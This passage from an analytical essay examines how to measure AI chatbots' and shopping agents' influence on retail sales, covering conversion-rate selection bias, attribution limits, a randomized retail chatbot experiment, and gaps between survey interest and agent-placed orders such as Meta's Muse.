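Visitors sent by a chatbot can have a high conversion rate even if the chatbot persuaded no one to buy. Imagine that 100 people want advice about jackets. If they all browse a shop's website and two of them buy, the conversion rate is 2 percent. If they ask a chatbot first, 80 might stop after reading its answer, while 20 click through to the shop and the same two buy. The conversion rate is then 10 percent, because the shop no longer counts the 80 people who did their browsing in the chatbot.

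Several findings suggest this kind of selection. IAB describes people who visit a retailer after using AI as "primed to purchase". Three-quarters of them came to check prices and deals, and many others wanted to confirm details such as color and size. Adobe's figures imply that AI visitors who put something in a basket were about 24 percent more likely to buy it than other visitors who did so, if both rates are per visit. Vartabedian (2026), in *Consumer AI use a boon for the holidays as AI traffic doubles*, reported that people using AI respond to brands' offers at a higher rate, as one would expect if they came looking for a deal.

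People who shop with AI also spend more to begin with. In IAB's study, they spent an average of $391 a month online, while AI users who didn't yet shop with it spent $290. So part of the gap in revenue per visit would probably exist even if chatbots gave useless advice.

Link counts can also understate chatbots' influence on sales. If a shopper spends half an hour with a chatbot, closes it and types a shop's name into a browser, the shop records an ordinary visit. In IAB's sessions, 78 percent of shoppers went to a retailer or marketplace at some point, but only 32 percent went there directly after using AI. Adobe's method therefore credits chatbots with some sales that would have happened anyway and misses others that they influenced.

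Random assignment avoids both problems. In the retail experiment by Fang and colleagues, access to a chatbot was randomly assigned, and sales rose by 16.3 percent. The shop's own chatbot answered questions from people already on its site, so the experiment isn't a direct test of ChatGPT or Meta AI. Still, it is a better guide to how much a chatbot can add to sales than a 90 percent gap between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't.

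### Where surveys and sales disagree

Between 11 and 31 percent of people, depending on the survey, were open to an agent that shops for them, yet agents placed about 0.016 percent of Black Friday orders. Part of the difference is that the survey figures are shares of people, not orders. A person willing to let an agent buy something may do so once a year and place a hundred other orders by hand.

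Agents also can't buy everywhere. Faisal reports that eBay has shut out other companies' agents and Amazon has shut out Muse, though Amazon and Meta are now in talks. Some of the people who were willing to use an agent probably shop mostly at places that don't allow one. Muse had also been available for less than three months. The count of agent orders may be too low, because an agent that fills in a checkout form through a browser can look like a person. People can also easily tell a researcher they would try an agent and then never do so.

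The high figures for using AI to choose products have a different weakness, because "using AI" can mean very little. IAB's definition includes Google's AI Overviews, so someone who reads the summary above some search results counts as well as someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour. If the Black Friday figure uses a similar definition, it could be accurate even if most shoppers have barely changed their habits.

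Muse's quick start is compatible with surveys such as Vogue Business's, in which most people said they would not outsource their shopping. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, and the 10 million who set up Muse by October were about 3 percent of them. Even if only 31 percent of adults are willing to outsource their shopping, the number of Muse users could grow ninefold before Meta had to win over anyone who said no.

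Muse's average purchase is above $200, which is harder to explain. IAB found that people check most carefully when a product costs $200 or more, taking four to six further steps after using AI, compared with one or two for products under $50. Travel bookings may account for much of Muse's high average, and its first users are probably unusually trusting. They may also check before they approve a purchase, which wouldn't appear in sales figures. Meta could find out by looking at how often people reject purchases Muse proposes and how often they return products.
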